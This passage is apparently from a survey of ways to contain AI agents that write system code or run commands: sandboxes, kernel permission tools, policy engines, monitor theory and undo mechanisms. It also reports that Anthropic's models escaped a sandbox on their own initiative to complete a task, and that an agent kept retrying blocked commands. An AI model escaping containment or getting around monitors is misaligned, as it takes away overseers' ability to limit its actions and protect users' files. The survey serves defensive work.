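In the cache tests, Vulcan beat all nine established policies in only 2 of 32 cases, though it ranked in the top three in 13. Its policies also took on average 13.4 times as long to run as FIFO, a considerable overhead for code that runs on every request. The task closest to the kernel was deciding which memory pages to keep in fast memory. One generated policy for this task was 14.2% better than an existing system on the benchmark used to develop the policy, and about equal on three others.

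### Composing kernel operations in IntentOS

Ranking suits decisions the system makes repeatedly, but is less useful when an application needs a procedure with several steps. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentOS, a modified Linux in which a model arranges prepared kernel operations into such procedures.

Their main example is starting a program. A Linux application usually does this with two system calls. `fork` copies the running process, and `execve` then replaces the contents of the copy with the new program. In the researchers' measurements, `fork` spent 78.89% of its time duplicating the description of the parent's memory, a duplicate that `execve` immediately discards. An alternative called `vfork` shares the memory instead, but the parent has to wait for the child.

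IntentOS divides system calls into smaller operations called micro-syscalls. An application describes what it wants in ordinary language, and a model outside the kernel returns a plan, a sequence of these operations that can include conditions and loops. The kernel, not the model, executes the plan. For starting a program, the model found a plan that shares the memory description and completes the remaining work inside the kernel, so the parent neither copies nor waits.

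Wang and colleagues claim that the kernel stays safe even if the plan is wrong or malicious, because each micro-syscall follows the same rules as an ordinary system call. Before running one, IntentOS checks its arguments in six ways:

- Any memory address from the application must be valid for that application.
- The object that the operation refers to must exist.
- Lengths and offsets must stay within bounds and must not overflow.
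- The caller must have the necessary permission or own the object.
- The operation must stay within the caller's resource limits.
- The options, or flags, must not form a forbidden combination.

Plans refer to kernel objects through handles instead of pointers. A handle is a reference that the kernel resolves, so a plan never contains the address of kernel data. A wrong handle might still identify the wrong object, but it can't cause a write to an arbitrary place in kernel memory.

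Each micro-syscall must also release any global kernel lock it takes before it returns, even if it fails. Locks stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, and if one step took a global lock and the plan left out the step that releases it, other tasks might wait forever. This rule reduces flexibility. One of the faster procedures in the paper deletes many files while locking their folder only once. Under the rule, the locking and deletions presumably have to happen inside a single operation that people wrote for the purpose, so a model couldn't have discovered this saving by combining smaller operations.

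A verifier also checks that every loop in a plan has a starting condition and a step that make it end. If an operation fails while the plan is running, IntentOS stops the plan, releases the resources it allocated, reverses the failed operation's internal effects and returns an error to the application.

Asking a model for a plan takes far too long for an ordinary system call, so IntentOS stores plans for reuse. The plans have placeholders for arguments, so the same plan can start a different program next time. Starting a program took 56 seconds when the model had to plan it and 4.56 milliseconds with a stored plan. A stored plan also gives developers something fixed to inspect, and IntentOS has a dry-run mode that creates a plan without executing it. But a wrong plan that nobody inspects will cause the same error every time IntentOS reuses it.

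### How well IntentOS works, and whether anyone tested its safety

In tests of IntentOS, four models given 31 requests involving files, memory and communication composed correct plans 98.38% of the time on average. When the same models received kernel source code and had to write new system calls for the same requests, they succeeded 66.74% of the time. This is good evidence that models find it easier to choose operations than to write them, although the comparison slightly favors IntentOS, since few developers would ask a model for a new system call when existing ones would work.

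The accuracy test covered only plans built from whole system calls, but the speed gains come from smaller micro-syscalls. IntentOS reduced the time a shell took to launch background jobs by up to 17.55% and the time `rm` took to delete files by up to 6.97%. No accuracy figure is available for plans built from micro-syscalls, which are harder to combine because some depend on others.

A plan can also be wrong without breaking any rule. About one plan in sixty failed the accuracy test. Suppose an application asks to delete the temporary files in a folder, and the plan deletes the source files as well. The user owns both, so all six checks pass. The paper describes reversing the operation that failed, but it doesn't describe any way to restore files that earlier steps deleted.

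The larger claim, that no plan can crash the kernel, is supported by a sensible design but not by any experiment. The evaluation covers accuracy, speed and compatibility with four versions of Linux. Wang and colleagues don't report running deliberately faulty plans, forcing operations to fail halfway, or calling micro-syscalls in random order.

Such tests matter because the pieces of a system call normally run in one fixed order, and the kernel code behind them may depend on that order. IntentOS has twelve micro-syscalls for starting programs. Using each of them once allows 479 million different orders, before considering arguments or repetition, so nobody can test them all. The researchers have to show instead that each operation is safe whatever ran before it. The rules on handles and locks help with this, but a single operation with a hidden dependence on an earlier one would break the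 guarantee. Running millions of random plans and counting the crashes would be a reasonable start.

### Who writes the safe operations

Fixed operations shift the burden of writing correct code to the people who write the operations. The effort varies greatly with the width of the interface. TuxBot's developers had to describe the allowed values and some of the dependencies for 41 settings, a small fraction of what Linux offers. Vulcan required 62 to 104 lines of code for each new task, and one 74-line template served all 32 cache cases. The safety of every generated function depends on the code behind those templates, about 3,500 lines in the library and another 3,500 in Anvil.

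IntentOS requires more care because its micro-syscalls are kernel code. A bug in one can do as much damage as any other kernel bug, and a generated plan might be the first thing to trigger it. The implementations also differ between kernel versions, so someone has to adapt them before an application can keep making the same request after an upgrade.

Mathematical proof could replace some of the trust in these people. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites seL4, a small kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification. Vulcan's trusted code is about the same size, so a similar proof seems conceivable, though it would take a lot of work. IntentOS's operations call into the rest of Linux, which is far larger, and a proof about the operations alone would have to assume that the code they call is correct.

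An agent's needs are hard to list in advance, so a fixed set of operations may have gaps. *L3M* (2026) gave an agent a set of prepared tools alongside a shell and ran it on 37 command-line tasks. Shell calls still made up 25.1% of all tool calls in the runs where a reviewer examined them, and the reviewer redirected only about 6% of the shell calls to a prepared tool. *L3M* did not tune the agent's instructions, so better prompting might lower the share. But even a task that needs the shell for only one step in twenty requires shell access, and a single shell command can delete a folder.

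## The case for running generated code on a machine that can be thrown away

If an agent needs a shell, its user can provide one on a disposable system. The agent may then install packages, change boot settings or even crash the kernel. When the work is finished or has gone wrong, the user deletes the system and starts a fresh one. This avoids the main difficulty with allowing only a fixed set of operations, which is predicting which commands the agent will need.

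Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models make failures rarer, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access, so Anthropic puts most of its effort into limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI similarly tells users of its coding agent, Codex, that they can rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

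### What each kind of isolation separates

The lightest methods rely on the host's own kernel. A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system. For example, a mount namespace limits a process to the folders placed in it, and a process namespace hides all the programs outside it. A container packages a program with the files it depends on and runs it inside a set of namespaces.

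Container systems have added more layers of isolation over the years, including cgroups, capabilities and seccomp, which blocks selected system calls (Moore and Zenla, 2025, *Goldilocks Isolation*). But the host's own kernel provides all of these layers, so a kernel bug that one container triggers can affect everything on the machine.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. Its main part, the Sentry, is a user-space program that answers most of the container's system calls itself. A helper called Gofer passes requests for files on to the host. The host's kernel therefore receives far fewer kinds of request, but it still handles some, which is why *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine.

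A microVM has its own real kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses features of the processor to confine the guest to its own memory. Firecracker, a common choice for agents, keeps the virtual machine small by emulating only a few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker as the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. The guest still shares the physical processor, memory and disk with the host. Moore and Zenla add that Firecracker depends on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so the host's kernel still has to work correctly.

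Programs that share a kernel can slow each other down even when the kernel has no bug. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program for 80 minutes and every ten minutes added another neighbour that used memory heavily, up to a total of seven. The program slowed down in ordinary containers and in gVisor, because all the programs on the machine were competing for the same locks in the host's memory management. It didn't slow down in Firecracker, where the guest kernel obtains its memory early and then divides it up itself. The test covered only memory, and microVMs on one machine still compete for the processor and the disk.

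A separate physical machine shares no kernel, memory or disk with the host, so only the network and any shared accounts connect the two. Companies can rent something close to this. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a disposable cloud PC. That PC is a virtual machine, but it doesn't run on the user's hardware.

### A kernel crash and a mass deletion

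An agent might write a kernel module that uses an invalid address and try to load it. Another agent, meant to clear out old files, might delete every file it can find.

| Where the agent runs | The faulty module | The mass deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the host, as root | The host's kernel fails | All files on the host |
| Container | Loading normally fails for lack of rights; with the right to load modules, the host's kernel fails | The container's files and any writable shared folder |
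| gVisor | Loading fails, because the substitute kernel isn't Linux | The same |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel fails and the host keeps running | The virtual disk and any writable shared folder |
| Separate machine | That machine fails | Its own disk and any writable network folder |

Stronger isolation does much to prevent generated code from crashing the host, but little to prevent it from deleting the user's documents. A container without shared folders already keeps those documents out of reach of a mistaken command, while a microVM with the user's whole home folder attached doesn't protect them, even though it has its own kernel. For protecting documents, the list of shared folders therefore matters more than the type of sandbox.

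For kernel components, the choice narrows to microVMs and separate machines. Testing a module in a container requires permission to load kernel modules, which containers normally lack, and granting it exposes the host. gVisor has no Linux kernel to test on. SchedCP, for example, tests its generated schedulers in a microVM.

These boundaries are also software and can fail. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its models had escaped a sandbox on their own initiative to complete a task.

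### What isolation costs

Two studies compare start-up times. *Nanvix* (2026) measured how long a small web server took to answer its first request when nothing was running beforehand. Moore and Zenla measured how long a container took to start fully from an image already on the machine, and included Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

| Isolation | First reply from a small web server (median) | Complete container start (average) |
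|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux process | 3 ms | not measured |
| Docker container | not measured | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | not measured | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Firecracker, from a saved snapshot | 69 ms | not measured |

The two columns aren't comparable, since they come from different machines and count different steps. Neither matches the "low hundreds of milliseconds" that *Tracekit Box* gives for Firecracker, which covers only booting the virtual machine. Both papers also present a rival product, and Moore and Zenla work for the company that sells theirs, so they have some interest in the established systems looking slow. Still, gVisor started considerably faster than Firecracker in both papers.

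Starting from a snapshot removes most of the wait. Microsoft's *Hyperlight* (2025) instead leaves out the guest operating system. Microsoft claims start-up times from microseconds to a few milliseconds, and *Nanvix* measured a median of 7.7 milliseconds to the first reply. But without an operating system there is no shell, so Hyperlight suits single functions better than agents.

Once the environment is running, isolation adds almost no time to pure calculation. In Moore and Zenla's prime-number test, the speeds of Docker, gVisor and Kata were within half a percent of each other. Firecracker ran at only half their speed, which Moore and Zenla attribute to poor use of its four virtual processors in their set-up.

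gVisor is slower at work that makes many system calls, because the Sentry has to intercept each one. In a web-server test, it took 220 milliseconds where Docker took 15. For compiling the Linux kernel, Moore and Zenla report that their own system was 5% slower than Docker and "59% faster than gVisor". Depending on how they calculated that percentage, gVisor took between 1.7 and 2.6 times as long as Docker. A developer who compiles all day would notice this.

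Virtual machines also use more memory, since each one holds its own kernel and services. *Nanvix* found that a gigabyte held 3.5 times fewer copies of the test program in Hyperlight's minimal virtual machines than as plain processes. Adding a very small operating system reduced the number by a similar factor, and a freshly started Linux microVM needed about ten times as much memory again. The test program was tiny, so these ratios would be lower for an agent. If an agent's tools need two gigabytes, the guest kernel adds a much smaller share.

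For most agents, the model causes more delay than the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads, while each reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. A one-second start-up is easier to accept once in an hour-long session than before every command. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that the set-up for containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

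Loading software into a sandbox can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents keep requesting new packages after their first step, because they choose each step only after seeing the result of the last. Snapshots from earlier sessions therefore often lack packages that the next session needs. Loading packages already on the disk took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds, several times as long as starting a microVM.

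### How developers isolate their own agents

Anthropic uses three designs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. Claude Code works on the developer's computer, inside a sandbox built from operating system features (Seatbelt on macOS, and namespaces through bubblewrap on Linux). It can write only to the project folder and reach only approved network addresses. Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary because Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands and can't be expected to judge them.

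The first version of Cowork also ran the agent's control program inside the virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and the agent couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the control program out and left only code execution inside.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in the company's internal usage. This is the developer's own figure, and the post doesn't give the number of people or sessions it covers. The figure measures convenience, because a command that stays inside the sandbox no longer needs a prompt. It doesn't measure how many files the sandbox protected, since a sandbox that allowed everything would eliminate prompts without protecting any files.

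*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) similarly reports that in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. A third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The 40% figure also comes from the developer, and it counts stops where Anthropic counts prompts, so the gap between 40% and 84% is weak evidence of which sandbox is better.

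Cursor decided against stronger isolation on macOS because virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory, and containers can run only Linux programs. It chose the Seatbelt sandbox, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but which Chrome and other major programs still use. Cursor also had to change what its agent sees when the sandbox blocks a command, because the agent kept repeating the command without asking for more permissions.

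OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in isolated containers. On a developer's machine, Codex can by default write only to the active project folder and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The settings OpenAI uses for its own staff, described in *Running Codex safely*, don't allow anyone to turn the sandbox off.

Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so OpenAI built one. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs commands under special user accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks network access for one of them. A command can write to a location only if its account has permission to write there and so does at least one identity on a short list that Codex attaches to the command. One of these identities exists only for the sandbox, and Codex gives it write access to the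 project folder but not to sensitive subfolders.

Microsoft has since announced its own system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which lets developers write one set of rules and apply it to several kinds of isolation. In June 2026 the company promised early previews of two. Process isolation restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, and session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop and clipboard. MicroVMs and Linux containers were planned for later. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes a separate session as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

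Nearly all of this information comes from the companies that sell the products. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews such tools, complains that sandbox makers rarely document them thoroughly enough for anyone to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account.

On developers' own computers, these companies have mostly chosen lightweight sandboxes that share the host's kernel. This is reasonable for ordinary programming, where an agent without root is much more likely to delete the wrong folder than to crash the kernel, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that writes drivers.

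### What has to leave the sandbox

Generated code is often useful only outside the sandbox. A scheduler for the host must eventually run on the host, and a coding agent has to change the developer's real project. Wiesen says OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, mainly because Codex needs the user's actual files, tools and settings, and a throwaway desktop would have to be set up each time and then connected to them. Compatibility is another problem. In *SideKernel* (2026), five microVM sandboxes for coding agents passed only 12 to 19 of 23 capability tests.

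Mistakes can reach the real system through any connection to it, most obviously a shared folder. Anthropic says that Claude could still damage the contents of a folder that a Cowork user has attached. Cowork therefore lets users attach a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option would have prevented the mass deletion, but an agent that can write to a file can presumably still replace its contents with something wrong.

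Files that an agent changes in a shared folder can also cause harm later, when the developer uses them outside the sandbox. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, keeps its data in a subfolder called `.git`. This subfolder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. If an agent changes a hook, the script runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer uses Git. Zed, another code editor, doesn't let its agent write to `.git` for this reason, and Codex treats the subfolder as read-only. The same precaution doesn't work for a project's build scripts, because the agent's task may be to edit them. A mistake in a build script can go unnoticed until the developer runs it with full rights.

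Credentials let an agent affect systems outside its machine. Even in a perfectly sealed microVM, an agent can delete a company's database if it has the password. Developers therefore keep passwords and keys away from the agent. Codex's cloud service makes them available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts. Cowork leaves them in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a temporary token with fewer rights.

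A disposable virtual machine offers less protection when the generated code controls real hardware. A driver for a particular graphics card has to run on that card at some point, and the few devices Firecracker emulates can't replace it. An engineer can assign the real card to a virtual machine, but a faulty driver may then leave the card unusable until the whole computer restarts. If the engineer assigns a real disk, any damage to it remains after the virtual machine is deleted.

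Supporters of isolation reply that the sandbox doesn't need to share much, because the agent can do all its experiments inside and only the final result has to come out. To develop a scheduler, the agent could load dozens of versions in a microVM. If one crashed the guest kernel, restarting would take a second or two. Only the source code of the best version would leave the microVM. An engineer would read and compile it, and the host's verifier would check it again. This also makes human review practical, because the engineer has to read only one version instead of all of them.

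For ordinary software, Git already supports this way of working. OpenAI advises developers to have Codex work on a separate branch (a parallel line of development), to apply its changes as patches and to review them as they would a colleague's. The web version of Claude Code enforces part of this. It keeps the real Git credentials outside the sandbox, where a proxy adds them only after checking that the agent is sending its work to the permitted branch. A bad change can then spoil that branch, but it doesn't affect the main version unless someone merges it.

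The less the test environment resembles the host, the less reliable its results are for deciding whether to promote code. A microVM with four virtual processors can't reproduce the contention on an 86-core server, so a scheduler may pass every test in the microVM and still perform badly on the server. SchedCP's canary stage is meant for such cases, but it runs the generated code on a machine that can't be thrown away.

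Some tasks also produce nothing to move from the disposable machine to the host. The agent that frees space on a laptop is supposed to delete real files from the laptop itself. If the user has another disk large enough, the agent could practise on a copy of the laptop's disk and then submit a list of folders to remove. The test would show that the laptop still starts without "data-old", but someone would still have to check whether the thesis in that folder exists anywhere else.

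## The case for granting rights action by action

Supporters of action-by-action permission would let the disk-cleaning agent work on the laptop itself. A program outside the model would check each action against rules the agent can't change, and block any action that breaks them.

Much of the appeal of granting rights action by action is that the system checks each action when the agent attempts it. A check at the moment of deletion already has the file's path, while anyone who reads the script beforehand has to predict what it will delete. A refusal also causes little disruption, because the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

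### What Linux can already refuse

The oldest rules are file permissions. Every file has an owner, and Linux uses the account a program runs under to determine whether it may read or change the file. An agent with its own account can't read or change the user's documents unless the user gives that account access. But the disk-cleaning agent normally runs under the user's account, so Linux can't distinguish its deletions from the user's.

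Capabilities help when an agent needs only part of root's power. To find out what is filling the disk, the agent may have to look into folders that belong to other accounts. According to the Linux man-pages, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH bypasses the permission checks on reading files and searching folders, so an agent could measure everything without gaining the right to change it. Because no capability covers only the logs, deleting another account's old logs takes CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which also bypasses the write checks on every file on the machine.

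Seccomp filters check the system calls a program makes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter receives the call's number and arguments but can't follow pointers. A program that deletes a file passes the path as a pointer to text in its memory, so a filter can forbid all deletion but can't permit it in only one folder. Filters have this limit because another part of the program could change the path between the check and the deletion. Depending on the filter's return value, the kernel runs the call, logs it, returns an error, passes it to a supervising program or kills the process. The documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other tools.

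Landlock adds rules on paths, and any program can use it without an administrator's help. A program first lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as writing to files or removing them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Linux then blocks these actions except beneath folders where a rule permits them. Once the program has applied its rules, it can add restrictions but never remove any, and every program it starts inherits them. The ordinary file permissions must also allow an action, so Landlock can't grant access that they deny.

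A harness can therefore start a new process, have that process restrict itself, and then run the agent's shell in it. No command the model sends to the shell can loosen those restrictions afterwards.

### Policy engines and approvals

A Landlock rule can't depend on whether a log is more than a month old or whether the user has asked for a deletion. To enforce conditions like these, developers add a policy engine to the harness. The engine checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call is executed.

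*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes an engine with two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until the condition holds. The choice matters when a fact is missing. If the engine has no information about backups, the prohibition "don't delete a folder that has no backup" lets the deletion through, while the precondition "delete only folders that have a backup" stops it. The engine takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a model's claim that the user has agreed has no effect.

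Some facts don't appear in any tool result. Only the laptop's owner knows whether "data-old" holds the last copy of a thesis, so a rule can at best require the owner's approval. In NOMOS, each approval covers a single attempt. If the attempt fails, the agent needs a new approval, because its next call may differ from the one the user agreed to. Approval protects the host only if the user reads the request, and people who use the system daily may not.

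A second model can review commands instead of a person. Unlike a rule about paths, it can consider what a command is for, but it takes longer. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, in which a model reviews every call that would change something, simulated conversations took 74% longer. NOMOS decides in microseconds without calling a model.

### A policy for the disk-cleaning agent

Suppose the laptop's owner gives the agent no capabilities and the following rules:

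| Action | Where | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| List names, sizes and dates | The home folder | Allow |
| Delete files | The browser's cache folder | Allow |
| Delete files unchanged for 30 days | The `logs` folder | Allow |
| Delete anything else | Anywhere | Refuse, and tell the agent to report the file to the owner |
| Any action not listed above | Anywhere | Refuse |

The agent deletes six gigabytes of browser cache. The rules allow this, and the browser will rebuild what it needs.

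Next the agent tries to delete "data-old". The harness blocks the deletion and returns an error that includes the rule, so the agent adds the folder to a list for the owner, who recognises the thesis inside it.

Then the agent finds a 12-gigabyte log that a running program is still writing to. Deleting it would break the 30-day rule and wouldn't free the space until the program closed the file. The agent tries to empty the file instead, leaving it in place with a size of zero. The owner wrote rules about deleting files but didn't think of emptying them, so the harness refuses under the last row. The laptop stays full, although emptying the log would probably have done no harm. If the last row said "allow", the agent could free the space, but it could also empty every file in "data-old" without deleting any.

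Landlock treats truncation, which shortens or empties a file, as a separate right, and kernels with the first two versions of Landlock's interface can't restrict it. On a laptop with such a kernel, Landlock alone wouldn't enforce the last row.

On a newer kernel, Landlock can enforce most of the table, but not the 30-day condition, because its rules specify only locations and kinds of access. The harness could offer a separate tool that checks a log's age before deleting it, and use Landlock to confine that tool to the `logs` folder. A bug in the tool might then delete a recent log, but not the thesis.

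### When a monitor can be exact

The log file shows both errors a rule can make, blocking something harmless and allowing something harmful. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a monitor can avoid both.

They treat a run as a sequence of actions and a policy as a set of forbidden sequences. If a sequence is forbidden, so is every longer one that starts with it. Before each action, the monitor considers the actions so far together with the proposed one, and either lets it happen or stops the program. Three definitions follow:

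- A monitor is sound if it stops every run before the run becomes forbidden.
- It is permissive if it never stops a run that is still permitted.
- It is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

Their theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether the policy forbids a given finite sequence. If no such algorithm exists, every sound monitor blocks infinitely many permitted sequences, and every permissive monitor lets infinitely many forbidden ones through.

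Suppose an agent can only list a folder (L), delete something from the cache (C), or delete something elsewhere (D). The policy forbids every sequence that contains D, so L, C, L is permitted but L, C, D is not. A monitor can enforce this policy exactly just by checking whether the next action is D. This requires a definite list of harmful actions and a monitor that observes every action and can stop it.

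Judging a program from its text before it runs is much harder. Suppose a script runs a long calculation and deletes the home folder if the calculation ever ends. A checker would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and as with eBPF programs, no checker can always do this. A monitor only has to block the deletion if the script attempts it.

The monitor loses this advantage when the harm lies in what the agent writes. Saving a build script is an ordinary action. Whether an arbitrary script would delete the user's files when run is undecidable, so no monitor can exactly enforce a rule against saving such scripts. A monitor that also covers the terminal where the developer later runs the script can stop the deletion then.

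*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a gate that blocks or replaces a single action and lets the session continue, which is closer to how agents work. Ray calls a gate sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, and transparent if it never blocks or alters anything while the agent's proposals comply. If the information its rules depend on is reliable, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when every violation of the policy occurs at a definite point in the sequence of actions and the gate has enough memory to recognise that point.

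A spending limit meets both conditions, because the gate only has to keep a running total. On the laptop, a limit of 5 gigabytes of deletions per session would allow a deletion of 3 gigabytes and another of 1.5, then refuse one of 1 gigabyte. A later deletion of 0.5 gigabytes would still pass, since a blocked action doesn't count towards the total.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The agent never definitely breaks this rule, because the confirmation might still come. If the gate allows the payment, it can't undo the payment later, and if it blocks the payment, it may block an agent that was about to confirm. "Back up every folder at some point after deleting it" would be unenforceable for the same reason, while "back up every folder before deleting it" is enforceable. Policy writers can often make an unenforceable rule enforceable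 by changing the order like this.

Letting the gate replace actions doesn't allow it to enforce any additional policies, though it can make refusals less disruptive. For example, the gate might move a folder to the trash instead of deleting it. This would be safe but useless for the disk-cleaning agent, since the folder would still take up the same space.

None of this establishes how often a monitor errs in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error, so a monitor for an undecidable policy can still be right nearly all the time. They also stress that an exact check always exists in principle for outputs of limited length, even if nobody knows how to build it.

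A judge can only estimate whether a folder such as "data-old" is valuable. Ray shows that, given this uncertainty, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of false blocks, which no combination of judges with the same information can beat. Adding a second model that reads the same list of names and sizes can at most bring the system closer to that minimum, whereas opening the files or asking the owner could lower it.

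### Tether and NOMOS

The command `python cleanup.py` doesn't show a harness which files the script will delete. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by running each command in a temporary layer over the file system, where its changes don't yet affect the real files, and recording its system calls. It translates the calls into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes; otherwise it discards them. A local proxy holds back network requests until the policy permits them.

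Tether also tracks where data came from. If the agent copies a confidential inventory into a report, the report becomes confidential too, so Tether may refuse an upload command it allowed a minute earlier. System calls don't show which bytes a program copied, so whenever a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missed transfers.

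NOMOS checks the names and arguments of tool calls but doesn't cover shell commands. Its contribution is a compiler that turns a written policy into rules. A language model extracts candidate rules from each sentence five times, and the compiler keeps those that appear in a majority of the attempts. Ordinary code also checks whether each rule can work. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for an airline's policy and 13% for a retailer's.

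| | Tether | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The effects of a command, before they reach the real files | The name and arguments of a tool call |
| What its developers proved or checked | Seven properties of the test policy, proved for action sequences of any length | That each rule can work with the available tools |
| What remains unproved | That Tether translates system calls into the right actions | That a rule means the same as its sentence, and that two rules don't block each other |
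| Test material | Recorded sessions of programming and system administration | Simulated customer service |
| Harmful actions | Blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes (airline) and from 30.8% to 6.9% (retail) |
| Harmless work | Blocked something in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions | Task success held steady or rose |

One property proved for Tether is that no permitted action changes a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions. This is close to what host safety requires. But the proof covers Tether's abstract actions, so it applies to the host only if system calls are translated into those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with generated cases and with an agent instructed to get around the monitor, and fixed the gaps they found.

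The researchers also ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews commands, on the same sessions. With its default rules, it caught 91.6% of the harmful sessions and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they gave it Tether's policy to read, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless sessions, fewer than Tether did, but caught fewer of the harmful ones (89.2%). In both versions it missed harmful behaviour inside scripts, and its verdict on the same session could change between runs.

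Tether's perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could model every action, which leaves out background processes and databases. Tether can block both outright, but agents that need them would then have to work without them. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions until it stopped blocking too much, so the 4.7% false-alarm rate may be optimistic for new tasks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, for example during a package installation, which a careful owner might have wanted to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through the whole disk, which opens every confidential file on it.

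When real harm is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the sessions stopped are harmless. If one session in a thousand contained a harmful action, Tether would stop that one and about 47 harmless ones.

The sessions were also recordings, so they can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Ray warns that error rates from recordings may not hold once a gate starts to influence the agent. NOMOS provides better evidence here because its agents kept working after a block. In the airline test, 119 of 353 changes complied with the policy without the gate, and 113 of 116 did with it. The gate removed nearly all the violations, while the number of compliant changes hardly fell. In the retail test, compliant changes rose from 423 to 542, which suggests that agents often corrected a call after a refusal. But gating a few well-defined flight-booking tools is much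 easier than gating a shell.

### Who writes the policy

The five lines of rules for the laptop still missed an ordinary file operation. Tether's test policy has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux. They had a language model propose and revise their own policy, and used the proofs to ensure that every revision preserved all seven properties. They then used each task's description to set which files were sensitive and which addresses the agent could contact.

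With NOMOS, people prepare a list of conditions the engine can test (34 for three customer service domains), and the model maps the policy's sentences to these conditions. A rule can pass every structural check and still mean the opposite of what its author intended. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old sessions and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

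A fixed policy also can't cover every task, so Progent has a model write a new one for each request. Yu and colleagues compared Progent with NOMOS on 16 banking tasks. Agents completed 79.2% of the tasks with no gate, 70.8% with NOMOS and 62.5% with Progent, although with so few tasks the difference between the two systems could be chance. Part of the problem was that requests left out details a policy needs. "Pay the bill, like last month" doesn't name the account, so a policy derived from it can't specify who may receive the money. Similarly, "Free some space" doesn't name a folder.

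The remaining option is to widen the policy during the session, as Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, does through "progressive permission". Landlock rules can't be loosened for a running process, so the harness would have to start a new process under wider rules, and the decision to do so must come from outside the model. An owner would probably want to approve only the actions that can't be undone. But Linux uses the same system call to delete a browser cache and a thesis, and Steinder and Franke point out that no existing operating system classifies actions as reversible or irreversible, or requires more authorisation for the irreversible ones.

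## The case for letting changes happen and undoing them

Linux can't distinguish a browser cache from a thesis, but this matters less if the owner can undo either deletion. Some engineers would therefore let the disk-cleaning agent delete files it classifies as useless, but keep the originals and show the owner afterwards which files were deleted. The owner then accepts the deletions or undoes them.

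Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make an early version of this argument for language models in *GoEX*. They argue that checking what code has done is often much easier than predicting what it will do. They call this checking "post-facto validation" and combine it with two safeguards. An undo function reverses an action where possible. Where it isn't, "damage confinement" limits the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Saving the state before every action could add a lot of overhead, so they suggest grouping actions and saving only between groups.

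Isolation alone isn't enough for them, because it can't ensure that the final state is the one the user wanted.

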